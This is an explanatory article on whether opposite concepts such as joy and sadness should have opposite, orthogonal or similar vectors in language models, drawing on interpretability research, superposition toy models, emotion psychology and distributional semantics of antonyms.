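# Semantic opposites in embedding geometry: should joy and sadness point in opposite directions, at right angles, or neither?

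## How concepts in a language model come to have angles between them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. The network represents text as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Words with related meanings often have arrows that point in similar directions, so researchers use the angles between arrows to study how meanings are related. It is less clear what angle to expect between opposites such as joy and sadness. Their arrows might point in opposite directions because their meanings are contrary, or in similar directions because both are emotions. There is also a serious argument for a right angle.

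### Embeddings, activations and unembeddings

A model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called the token embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. As Luisto (2025) points out in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, token embeddings do not depend on context, so "sad" has the same one in "a sad excuse" as in "she felt sad". A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position using the vectors at other positions. These revised vectors are the model's internal activations, and they can differ between the two uses of "sad".

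After the last layer, one vector stands for the whole context so far. The model also holds a second learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, whose job is to score that token as the next word. The score, or logit, is the dot product of the context vector and the unembedding vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, where λ(x) is the vector for the context x and γ(y) the unembedding vector for the token y:

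P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. (Park and colleagues call λ(x) an embedding, but it is different from the token embedding at the input.) Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "joy", "sadness" and "table", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

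In this formula, the odds of "joy" against "sadness" depend only on the difference between their logits, which is λ(x) · (γ(joy) − γ(sadness)). Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector would shift all the logits by the same amount, so no probability would change. But the angle between γ(joy) and γ(sadness) would change, because angles are measured from the origin. Park and colleagues show that stretching or skewing the whole unembedding space also leaves every prediction unchanged if the context vectors are adjusted to compensate. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product as a measure of similarity between words. Park and colleagues propose replacing it with the causal inner product, on which the case for right angles depends.

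### From examples to a concept vector

Researchers want a vector for the concept of sadness, not just for the word "sadness". The assumption that one exists is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that networks represent concepts as directions, and that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn" at the same time.

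The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The claim that the hypothesis holds for some concepts is hard to refute, so the survey recommends testing it one case at a time, for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. One case in the survey shows how much the definition of the concept can matter. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Classifiers that distinguished white stones from black reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

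The simplest way to get a concept vector is to run the model on many texts that express sadness, record the activations at one layer, and average them. Such an average also contains whatever sad texts have in common with all other texts, so most researchers subtract a second average, taken over texts that do not express sadness. The result is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

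In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) build their vectors this way from 72 contrastive prompts per concept. They then check each vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations and seeing whether the concept turns up in the output. A second method is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the vector. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and sums the results.

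The two methods can give different angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference of means and a set of probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though computers store both as lists of the same length. Multiplying the first entry of every activation by ten also multiplies the first entry of the difference of means by ten, but a probe then needs a first weight one tenth as large to give the same scores. A cosine between two difference vectors therefore measures something different from a cosine between two probes.

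Both methods also need a comparison class, the texts that count as "without the concept". For sadness, these might be neutral texts, texts about all other emotions, or texts about joy alone, and the choice can change the resulting angle. In the extreme case, the vector is computed against the opposite alone. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Stories to Features* for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist, with 1,000 generated stories for each pole. They hold that the direction depends on the pair, since the same concept set against a different opposite can yield a different vector. They obtained the antagonist's vector by negating the concept's vector, so the cosine between the two is always exactly −1 and carries no information about the model.

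With eight stories per pole, their vectors sorted unseen stories fairly well, but two vectors computed from separate batches of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. Vectors computed from two halves of the full set had a cosine of 0.99. A concept vector computed from a few examples can therefore work as a detector even when its direction is too unstable for measuring angles.

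### What a cosine measures

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point opposite ways, whatever their lengths. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

Imagine a model with only two dimensions. The horizontal one records valence, that is, how positive or negative an emotion is, and the vertical one records how emotional a text is at all. Joy and sadness then differ in the first number and share the second:

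| Joy | Sadness | Cosine | Joy minus sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 0.6 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 | (2, 0) |

The two emotions are equally far apart in valence in every row. Only the amount of "emotion in general" varies, and that alone moves the cosine from clearly positive through zero to clearly negative.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let *s* be the midpoint of the two vectors and *d* half their difference, so that joy is *s* + *d* and sadness is *s* − *d*. Their dot product is then |*s*|² − |*d*|², so the cosine is positive if *s*, the part they share, is longer than *d*, negative if it is shorter, and zero if they are equally long. Centring, which means subtracting a mean vector from every vector, changes *s* but not *d*. Subtracting their midpoint from both joy and sadness reduces *s* to zero and makes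 the cosine −1, as it would for any two different vectors. Subtracting the average of a hundred emotions has a smaller effect, but it also moves the cosine towards −1 to the extent that joy and sadness share what emotions in general have in common.

The neutral value for a cosine is not always zero. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in thirteen older models of the BERT, GPT-2 and T5 families. Most were positive, and values near −1 were practically absent. The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT. The standard deviation in the smallest GPT-2 was about 0.05, so two tokens at a right angle would be about five standard deviations less similar than an average pair. These figures describe raw embeddings, so they do not carry over to the inner layers of recent models, but they show why a cosine needs a baseline from the same space.

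### Two vectors, or one direction between them

Discussions of joy and sadness often treat two questions as one. The first is what angle lies between the joy vector and the sadness vector when each is obtained separately. This has to be measured, and the table above shows how the angle could take any value. The second is whether there is a single contrast direction, joy minus sadness.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a contrast direction for any pair. Joy minus sadness and sadness minus joy are the same vector with the sign flipped, so the cosine between them is −1 by definition, whatever the model has learned. Testing for a general direction from sadness to joy requires comparing different pairs. If there is one, "happy" minus "sad", "laugh" minus "weep" and "delighted" minus "miserable" should all point roughly the same way.

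Park and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They used 27 concepts, including gender, plurality and translation, each with a list of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of all the other pairs in the list and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up far better than random ones.

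The result was different for temperature. Cowley and colleagues computed vectors for eighteen water words, from ice and slush to boiling water and steam, and for temperatures in degrees, in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They then subtracted the colder vector from the warmer one in each pair. At a middle layer, the average cosine between these differences was only 0.16 for the water words and 0.17 to 0.24 for the temperatures in degrees, so they concluded that neither set has one dominant "warmer" direction. They suspect that the vectors lie along a curve. Snow and steam differ in many ways besides temperature, which may lower the cosine for the water words but doesn't explain the low values for the temperatures in degrees. So a scale that people consider one-dimensional need not be a straight line in a model, and a model may not have a single joy-minus-sadness direction.

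### Kinds of opposites

Linguists have long distinguished several kinds of opposites. Gradable opposites, such as hot and cold or long and short, lie on a scale with a middle range, so a bath can be neither hot nor cold. Complementary opposites, such as alive and dead, have no middle, so whatever is not one must be the other. Relational opposites, such as buy and sell or husband and wife, describe the same relationship from its two sides, so every sale is also a purchase. The borders between these kinds are not sharp. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) puts hot and cold in a class of "disjoint" opposites because neither word covers the lukewarm range between them.

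Happy and sad are opposites with a middle ground, since a person who is not happy may be sad or may feel little of either. Mohammad and colleagues cite a classification from the Educational Testing Service that lists the pair as contraries, along with old and young, and puts alive and dead in a separate category. Because the absence of joy is different from the presence of sadness, it is unclear what a negative amount of joy should represent in a model.

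Opposites tend to share many properties and differ noticeably on one dimension, an observation Mohammad and colleagues take from the linguist D. Alan Cruse. A giant and a dwarf both live, eat, walk and think, but differ in height. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of vector models of word meaning, makes the same point about hot and cold, which are both kinds of temperature. Joy and sadness are both emotions, but differ in valence. In the two-dimensional example, the vertical entry represents the shared category and the horizontal entry represents the difference.

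### Opposite, nearby or orthogonal

Joy and sadness should point in opposite directions if a good representation works like a signed scale, where more of one means less of the other. They should point in similar directions if it reflects everything the two have in common. They should be orthogonal if they are causally separable, meaning that one can vary either without changing the other. Language and gender are separable in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. It is much less clear whether joy and sadness are separable.

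Of the three, the right angle is the hardest to interpret, because unrelated vectors are also nearly orthogonal. In a space of *n* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*n* in size, which for 768 dimensions is 0.036. A cosine near zero between joy and sadness could mean that the model represents them as two separate emotions. It could equally mean that the method returned two arbitrary vectors, or that the shared part and the difference happened to balance, as in the middle row of the table. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as how unrelated concepts score under the same method or how steering with the vectors changes the model's output. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) supports this caution. It compared the cosines of synonyms, antonyms and random words at several depths of a model and found them a poor guide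 to which words were antonyms, although trained probes could recover the relation.

In 2024, critics of a method based on the causal inner product reported that it put joy and sadness at right angles in Google's Gemma-2B model, and counted this against the method. Its defenders replied that the theory had never predicted opposite directions, because some contexts make both words more likely.

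## The case for opposite directions

Two arguments support the critics' expectation that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions. First, joy and sadness look like the two ends of a single scale, and one line is enough to represent a scale. Second, a network with more concepts than dimensions can fit more of them in by placing two concepts at opposite ends of the same line, as long as they rarely occur together.

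### Joy and sadness as the ends of a scale

Psychologists placed words in geometric spaces long before language models existed. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) presented the semantic differential, a questionnaire for measuring a concept's connotations. According to Simply Psychology's *Semantic Differential Scale*, large samples of respondents rated people, objects and abstract nouns on many seven-point scales, each running between two opposite adjectives such as good and bad, strong and weak, or hot and cold. Three broad dimensions underlay these scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies in some thirty language communities found the same three dimensions.

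Joy and sadness should have opposite signs on evaluation, the dimension closest to valence, which pushes their cosine towards −1. But every scale in the questionnaire runs between two mutually exclusive adjectives, and none measures whether a concept is an emotion. The coordinates therefore capture almost nothing that joy and sadness have in common as emotions.

Penn State's *Dimensional Models* describes how James Russell developed his 1980 circumplex model of emotion. He asked participants to sort 28 emotion words into categories by how similar they seemed. He then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items as points so that similar ones lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The words formed a rough circle around two axes, valence and activation (from sleepy to highly aroused). Russell described the circle with eight landmarks at intervals of 45 degrees: pleasure at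 0, then excitement, arousal, distress, displeasure at 180, depression, sleepiness and relaxation.

In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled that he first drew the circle on a chalkboard as an undergraduate assistant, guided only by intuition. The evidence mostly supported his drawing. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) reviews studies that recovered the circle from word judgments in several cultures and from children's judgments of facial expressions. Russell also asked people how they felt at that moment, and the correlations between their answers produced nearly the same circle. A later reanalysis of several published datasets typically put the angle between "happy" and "sad" at about 170 degrees, a cosine of −0.98.

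That is the best evidence in psychology for opposite directions, but the angle depends on where the circle has its centre. A correlation coefficient is itself a cosine: subtract the average rating from each list of ratings, treat the two lists as vectors, and compute the cosine between them. Centring is thus part of the calculation. Multidimensional scaling uses only distances between points, which stay the same wherever the origin is, and the usual practice is to put the origin in the middle of the points. With 28 emotion words, that is the middle of the emotions. The circumplex is a good reason to expect joy and sadness to be anti-aligned once the average emotion has been subtracted from both. It gives no reason to expect a negative cosine between the raw vectors. (Whether language models arrange emotions in a circle at all is a matter for the measurements of 2025 and 2026.)

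### Evidence that positive and negative feeling are separate

From the 1950s onwards, several psychologists found that pleasant and unpleasant feelings were only weakly correlated. People who reported many pleasant feelings did not necessarily report few unpleasant ones. By the 1990s, many researchers believed that positive and negative feeling were independent dimensions.

David Watson and Auke Tellegen gave this idea its most influential form in 1985. They kept the circle but rotated the axes by 45 degrees because, according to Penn State, the largest clusters of words lay between Russell's axes. They called the new axes Positive Affect and Negative Affect, and scores on the questionnaires they later built to measure the two correlated only weakly. Watson and Lee Anna Clark went further in 1997, stating as a general principle that feelings of opposite valence have a weak negative correlation.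 Carroll, Yik and colleagues dispute this claim in *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect*.

Many readers misunderstood the names of the axes. Positive Affect meant pleasant, activated states, such as enthusiasm, and Negative Affect meant unpleasant, activated states, such as nervousness. Happiness and sadness have only moderate activation and belong to neither. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, show why the two axes are independent even if pleasant and unpleasant are perfect opposites. Let *x* be valence and *y* activation, independent and in standard units. Enthusiasm is then *x* + *y* and nervousness is −*x* + *y*. Their covariance is the variance of *y* minus the variance of *x*, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

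This is the same balance as in the middle row of the earlier table, with activation as the shared part. "Excited" and "distressed" lie 90 degrees apart on the circle, so a cosine near zero between them in a language model is what the circumplex predicts. "Pleased" and "depressed" lie 135 degrees apart, and "excited" and "depressed" 180. The choice of words can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model.

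Activation is only part of the explanation. In *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998) add measurement error and the selection of items. The most surprising factor is the form of the question. In *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, Russell and Carroll (1999) argue that the correlation between two opposites depends on this form, so earlier researchers were wrong to predict a fixed, strongly negative correlation.

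Suppose that a person's feeling really is a single number *v*, positive for happy and negative for sad. Now ask two separate questions, "how happy are you?" and "how sad are you?", each with "not at all" as its lowest answer. A happy person answers *v* to the first and 0 to the second, and a sad person answers 0 and −*v*. On a graph of one answer against the other, everyone lies on one of the two axes, so the points form an L. If *v* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each answer has an average of 1/√(2π). The product of the two answers is always 0, so their covariance is −1/(2π), or about −0.159. Each answer has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Dividing the first by the second gives

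correlation = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467

So a feeling that varies along only one dimension produces a correlation less than half as strong as many researchers had looked for, and random errors in the answers weaken it further. A moderate negative correlation between labels for joy and sadness is therefore compatible with the two being exact opposites on a single line.

Many questionnaires made the question even harder to settle, because respondents did not read the lowest answer as "neutral". Larsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and Russell in which participants labelled the unmarked points on a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy". All of them wrote a negative word such as "sad" or "bad" at the lowest unmarked point, and most placed neutral near the middle. When Carroll and Russell first asked people whether they felt happy at all, and then how happy, only 11% reported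 feeling both happy and sad.

In their published comment on Russell and Carroll's review, Watson and Tellegen agreed that self-reported feeling has a dimension running from happy to sad, and said they had never argued that apparent opposites are independent. The case for treating "happy" and "sad" as opposites is therefore stronger than the case for "positive affect" and "negative affect". However, Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023), a post by a former emotion researcher, describes the dispute as unresolved.

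### Happy and sad at the same time

Mixed feelings are a more serious challenge to the single scale. In the evaluative space model, which John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson published in 1994, one system responds to things worth approaching and another to things worth avoiding. Usually one rises as the other falls, but one can also change alone, or both can rise together. Some of the evidence comes from rats, which made the facial movements of liking and disgust in rapid alternation when they tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. If the two tastes had cancelled out, the rats would have reacted as if the liquid were tasteless.

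Larsen and colleagues tested whether people can feel happy and sad together, using Carroll and Russell's strict question format. In March 1999 they surveyed 177 people at a cinema in Columbus, Ohio, either before or after they saw *Life Is Beautiful*, a tragicomic film about a father and son in a concentration camp. They also surveyed students who were moving out of their dormitories or had just graduated, and compared each group with students on an ordinary day.

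| Situation | Both happy and sad, ordinary or before | Both happy and sad, emotional occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 10% | 44% |
| Moving out | 16% | 54% |
| Graduation | 20% | 50% |

Careless answering or a tendency to say yes would also have led more people to report other pairs of opposite feelings together, but people were no more likely to report being both calm and tense after the film, or on the day they moved out or graduated. The correlation between happiness and sadness was close to zero on both moving-out day (−0.02) and graduation day (−0.16).

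Some details weaken the result. After the film, 54% reported both feelings when the sadness question came first and 35% when it came second, but at graduation the order had the opposite effect. Students moving out did not rate themselves as more "bittersweet" than students on an ordinary day, perhaps because a quarter of a comparable group couldn't define the word. People may also have switched quickly between the two feelings, though that makes later experiments harder to explain. In those, viewers pressed one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad, and they spent more time pressing both during bittersweet scenes.

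On ordinary days, at least four out of five people did not report both happiness and sadness, and Larsen and colleagues accept the circumplex, in which the two are opposites, as a description of typical experience. They object to the stronger claim that any amount of happiness excludes sadness.

### What the two views predict for vectors

All these studies are about people, while a language model learns from what people write. The similarity judgments behind the circumplex are about the meanings of words, so they may carry over fairly directly to a model. Mixed feelings matter here only if people write about them. The case for nearby directions covers how often joy and sadness appear together in real text.

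If joy and sadness are the ends of one scale, their vectors should have a cosine near −1 once the average emotion vector is subtracted. Steering by subtracting sadness should have much the same effect as adding joy. A text about a graduation, full of pride and regret, should lie near an emotionally neutral text, because the two contributions cancel.

If positive and negative feeling come from separable systems, the model must represent the graduation text differently from a neutral one. That excludes a cosine of exactly −1, but very little else. If the joy and sadness vectors each have length 1, their sum has length 1.41 at a right angle. At a cosine of −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees, the sum still has length 0.63, so a bittersweet text would be well away from neutral. The evidence on mixed feelings therefore counts against exactly opposite vectors but not against mostly opposite ones, and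 it does not favour a right angle over any other angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

### Packing two concepts into one dimension

The argument from economy does not rely on meaning. It comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a particular emotion, and corresponds to what earlier paragraphs called a concept.

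Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Most are zero, because most features are absent from any given input, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to compress it into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the compressed one:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W x* + *b*)

The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. It is also common in sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in real models. The bias *b* is a list of constants. Each column of *W* is the vector for one feature, so the angles between features are the angles between columns. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

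The smallest interesting case compresses two features into one dimension. If the features are joy and sadness, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of zero, the compressed number is joy minus sadness.

| Input (joy, sadness) | Compressed | Before the ReLU | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

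When only joy is present, the shared dimension also produces a reading of −1 for sadness. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of side effect "interference." The ReLU sets this negative reading to 0, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. When both features are fully present, the compressed number is 0 and both are lost. When they are present in unequal amounts, the weaker feature is lost and the stronger one comes out smaller than it was.

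This small network works like Russell and Carroll's two questions. The compressed number corresponds to *v*, and the two outputs correspond to the answers to "how happy?" and "how sad?". Like the single scale, the network fails for a person who leaves *Life Is Beautiful* feeling both happy and sad.

The general rule follows from the error that training reduces. In a network without a ReLU, interference between features *i* and *j* adds error that grows with (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)². A negative dot product therefore adds as much error as a positive one of the same size, and the trained network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, zero bias and only one feature present at a time, the error from interference becomes ReLU(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)², which is zero for any angle of 90 degrees or more.

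How much opposite weights save depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose joy and sadness are each present in a tenth of inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the biases are zero. The average squared error in one dimension works out as follows:

| Weights for joy and sadness | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (opposite) | 0 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
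| 0.71 and 0.71 (same direction) | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 0 (sadness dropped) | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Opposite directions work perfectly for features that never occur together. For features that always occur together, a shared direction is about four times better, because the network at least keeps their combined strength. The most important result for the argument about opposites is in the middle column, where two unrelated features also do best when they point in opposite directions, because they rarely occur together.

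### What training produced for correlated and anti-correlated features

Elhage and colleagues tested how relationships between features affect their arrangement. In their correlated sets, the features are either all present or all absent, although their strengths vary independently. They compare these sets to the fur, ears and eyes of an animal in a picture. In their anti-correlated sets, at most one feature can be present at a time.

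They first trained networks with four features in two dimensions, so that they could draw the vectors on a plane. In networks with two anti-correlated pairs, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions, while in networks with two correlated pairs, they were at right angles. If the four vectors fill both ends of two perpendicular axes, each correlated feature must be directly opposite a member of the other pair, even though the two are unrelated in the data.

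With three correlated pairs, two dimensions no longer had room for all the partners to be at right angles. The six vectors formed a hexagon with partners side by side, 60 degrees apart. When the features became more common, the partners began to merge, until a single vector represented both. A larger network represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The features in each set were almost perfectly at right angles to one another, and the overlap was between the sets.

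The toy model supports opposite directions for concepts that exclude each other, under its own definition of exclusion, and right angles for features that occur together. If joy and sadness often appear in the same texts, the economy argument is a reason not to give them opposite directions.

### How far the argument from economy reaches

"Anti-correlated" in these experiments means only that two features never occur together. That is true of joy and sadness in many texts, but also of sadness and plate tectonics. A vector has only one opposite direction, so sadness cannot be opposite to everything it excludes. For *n* vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs cannot be below −1/(*n* − 1), because otherwise their sum would have a negative squared length. The limit is −1 for two vectors and −0.5 for three. If six emotions all excluded one another equally, the lowest possible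 average would be −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees, which is closer to orthogonal than to opposite. Mutual exclusion therefore doesn't explain why joy in particular would be the opposite of sadness, and nothing else in the toy model does either.

Elhage and colleagues' experiments with unrelated features confirm this. They trained networks with 400 independent, equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. Over a wide range of rarity, the networks used half a dimension per feature, with the features arranged in exactly opposite pairs. The paired features were unrelated, so a cosine near −1 between two vectors in such a network would not show that they represented opposites. As the features became rarer still, triangles, pentagons and other shapes replaced many of the pairs.

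The pressure toward opposite directions also disappears when the network has enough dimensions. Because negative interference adds nothing to the loss, an obtuse angle is as good as a right angle, but no better, when only one feature is present at a time. When both are present, a right angle is better because neither feature interferes with the other. If a network has a spare dimension, moving joy and sadness from a right angle to opposite directions therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and slightly increases it if the two ever occur together. In a related toy task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), a network with as many dimensions as classes learned to represent the classes at right angles.

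Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has only 4,096 dimensions in which to distinguish more than 128,000 tokens. But the number of *almost* orthogonal vectors a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension, so a large model could represent a great many concepts at angles close to 90 degrees, with small errors, before it needed to place any two exactly opposite. The opposite pairs in the toy experiments appear in spaces of only one, two or thirty dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

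Stevinson and colleagues also measured how far the relationships between features determine the final arrangement. Their network was trained to compress evidence for seven classes into two dimensions and then pick the class with the most evidence. They repeated the training from different random starting points and compared the cosines between class vectors across 45 pairs of runs for each kind of data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied greatly from run to run. When certain classes always appeared in pairs, the partners ended up at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, almost every run produced the same arrangement, apart from rotation.

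The angle between two features can therefore depend on the random initialization when the data contain little information about how the features relate, but it can be highly reproducible when each feature has a definite relationship to all the others. Emotions plausibly resemble the ring more than the independent case. However, none of the three conditions included mutually exclusive classes, so the experiment does not directly support the prediction that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions. The right angles between partners do agree with what Elhage and colleagues found for correlated features.

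Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers come closer to a test. They trained networks on several collections of labelled photographs, including CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, dogs, ships and trucks, and narrowed the layer just before classification to control how crowded it was. With only two dimensions for the ten classes, the average absolute cosine between class vectors was 0.61. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.12. In both cases, the pattern of cosines was similar across training runs and reflected what the classes look like.

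Stevinson and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10, the vector for "cat" lay closer to the vector for "dog" because the two animals share visual features. A rule based on exclusion alone would not predict this, since every photograph has exactly one label and cat and dog therefore exclude each other as strictly as any anti-correlated pair in the toy model. The toy model could not have produced this closeness, because its features enter as separate numbers with nothing in common. Joy and sadness have much more in common than those features do, since both are emotions and people write about them in many of the same ways.

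## The case for nearby directions

Language models learn the words "joy" and "sadness" from text, where the two appear in many of the same contexts. For example, a person can feel, hide or share either one. Training tends to give words used in similar contexts similar vectors, so opposites often end up close together.

### Why opposites have similar contexts

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed the distributional hypothesis in 1954, which holds that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Opposites are its best-known problem because they can appear in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the adjective.

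Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word *w* goes with a context *c*, such as another word nearby. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ ( P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*)) )

A PMI of 0 means two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. The invented counts below show how often "hot", "cold" and "treaty" occur near five other words, with the PMI in brackets. Each column adds up to 100, so the chance level for a row is its average.

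| Context | hot | cold | treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 42 (0.49) | 42 (0.49) | 6 (−2.32) |
| weather | 28 (0.49) | 28 (0.49) | 4 (−2.32) |
| burn | 12 (0.58) | 6 (−0.42) | 6 (−0.42) |
| shiver | 6 (−0.42) | 12 (0.58) | 6 (−0.42) |
| government | 12 (−1.50) | 12 (−1.50) | 78 (1.20) |

"Hot" and "cold" differ in the rows for "burn" and "shiver" but agree in the other three. If each word's vector is its column of PMI values, the cosine between "hot" and "cold" is 0.69, and the cosine of either with "treaty" is −0.65. "Hot" and "cold" are close only because the table also includes "treaty", a word unrelated to temperature. Without it, the rows on which they agree would all have a PMI of 0, and the cosine between them would be −0.94, even though their own counts would not change.

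Skip-gram, a method in the word2vec software that Google released in 2013, learns one vector for each word and another for each context. Training raises the dot product for word-context pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for random pairs. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that this amounts to factoring a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, so the dot product of a word vector and a context vector approximates the pair's PMI minus a constant. Two words with similar PMI values across contexts therefore need similar dot products with all the context vectors, which gives them similar vectors.

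### How close opposites come

The early evidence comes from the word vectors of the 2010s, which language models have largely replaced. GloVe, a method from 2014, also learns from co-occurrence counts. Ali, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* that GloVe's top neighbours for "small" include "tiny" and "little", but also "large" and "big", and irrelevant words such as "very" and "some". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list "west", "north" and "south" among the nearest neighbours of "east", and "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among those of "expensive".

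Opposites can even be closer than synonyms. Mohammad and colleagues found in 2013 that a set of opposites had more similar contexts, on average, than a set of synonyms, and both sets scored higher than random pairs. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) later found a slight lead for synonyms in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*. They computed skip-gram cosines for 2,100 pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs, half synonyms and half antonyms. A randomly chosen synonym pair had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

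People distinguish synonyms from antonyms much better than an overall similarity score does. In a 1991 experiment, Walter Charles and George Miller removed pairs of words from sentences and asked participants which word belonged in which gap. Participants often confused synonyms but rarely confused antonyms, so the contexts must contain clues that the score misses. Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013) looked for these clues in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model*. They expected nouns to be of little use, because a man, a woman or a child can be happy, unhappy or sad. They expected verbs to help more, because a happy man smiles, laughs and sings, while a sad man cries, frowns and moans. Their best classifier correctly labelled 70.6% of pairs in a set of German adjectives with 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs.

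In the invented table, "burn" and "shiver" correspond to these verbs. They separate "hot" from "cold", but the other rows outweigh them in the cosine. Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the weights. For "formal", their method gives a high weight to a context such as "conception", which occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal". It gives a weight near zero to "issue", which occurs with both. When they built similar information into skip-gram training, the 65% rose to 90% for adjectives, 81% for verbs and 72% for nouns. But the method relies on dictionary lists of synonyms and antonyms, so the improvement does not come from text alone.

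Ordinary word vectors already contain much of the information needed to tell synonyms from antonyms. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a small network to map existing vectors into a new space where synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. They trained it on about 65,000 pairs, none of which contained a word from the test pairs. A classifier sorted the test pairs into synonyms and antonyms with 65 to 73% accuracy using the original vectors, depending on their type, and 75 to 88% using the new ones. The network had no information about the test words except their original vectors, so whatever distinguished the synonyms from the antonyms must have been present there. It still placed some opposites close together, including "give" and "receive".

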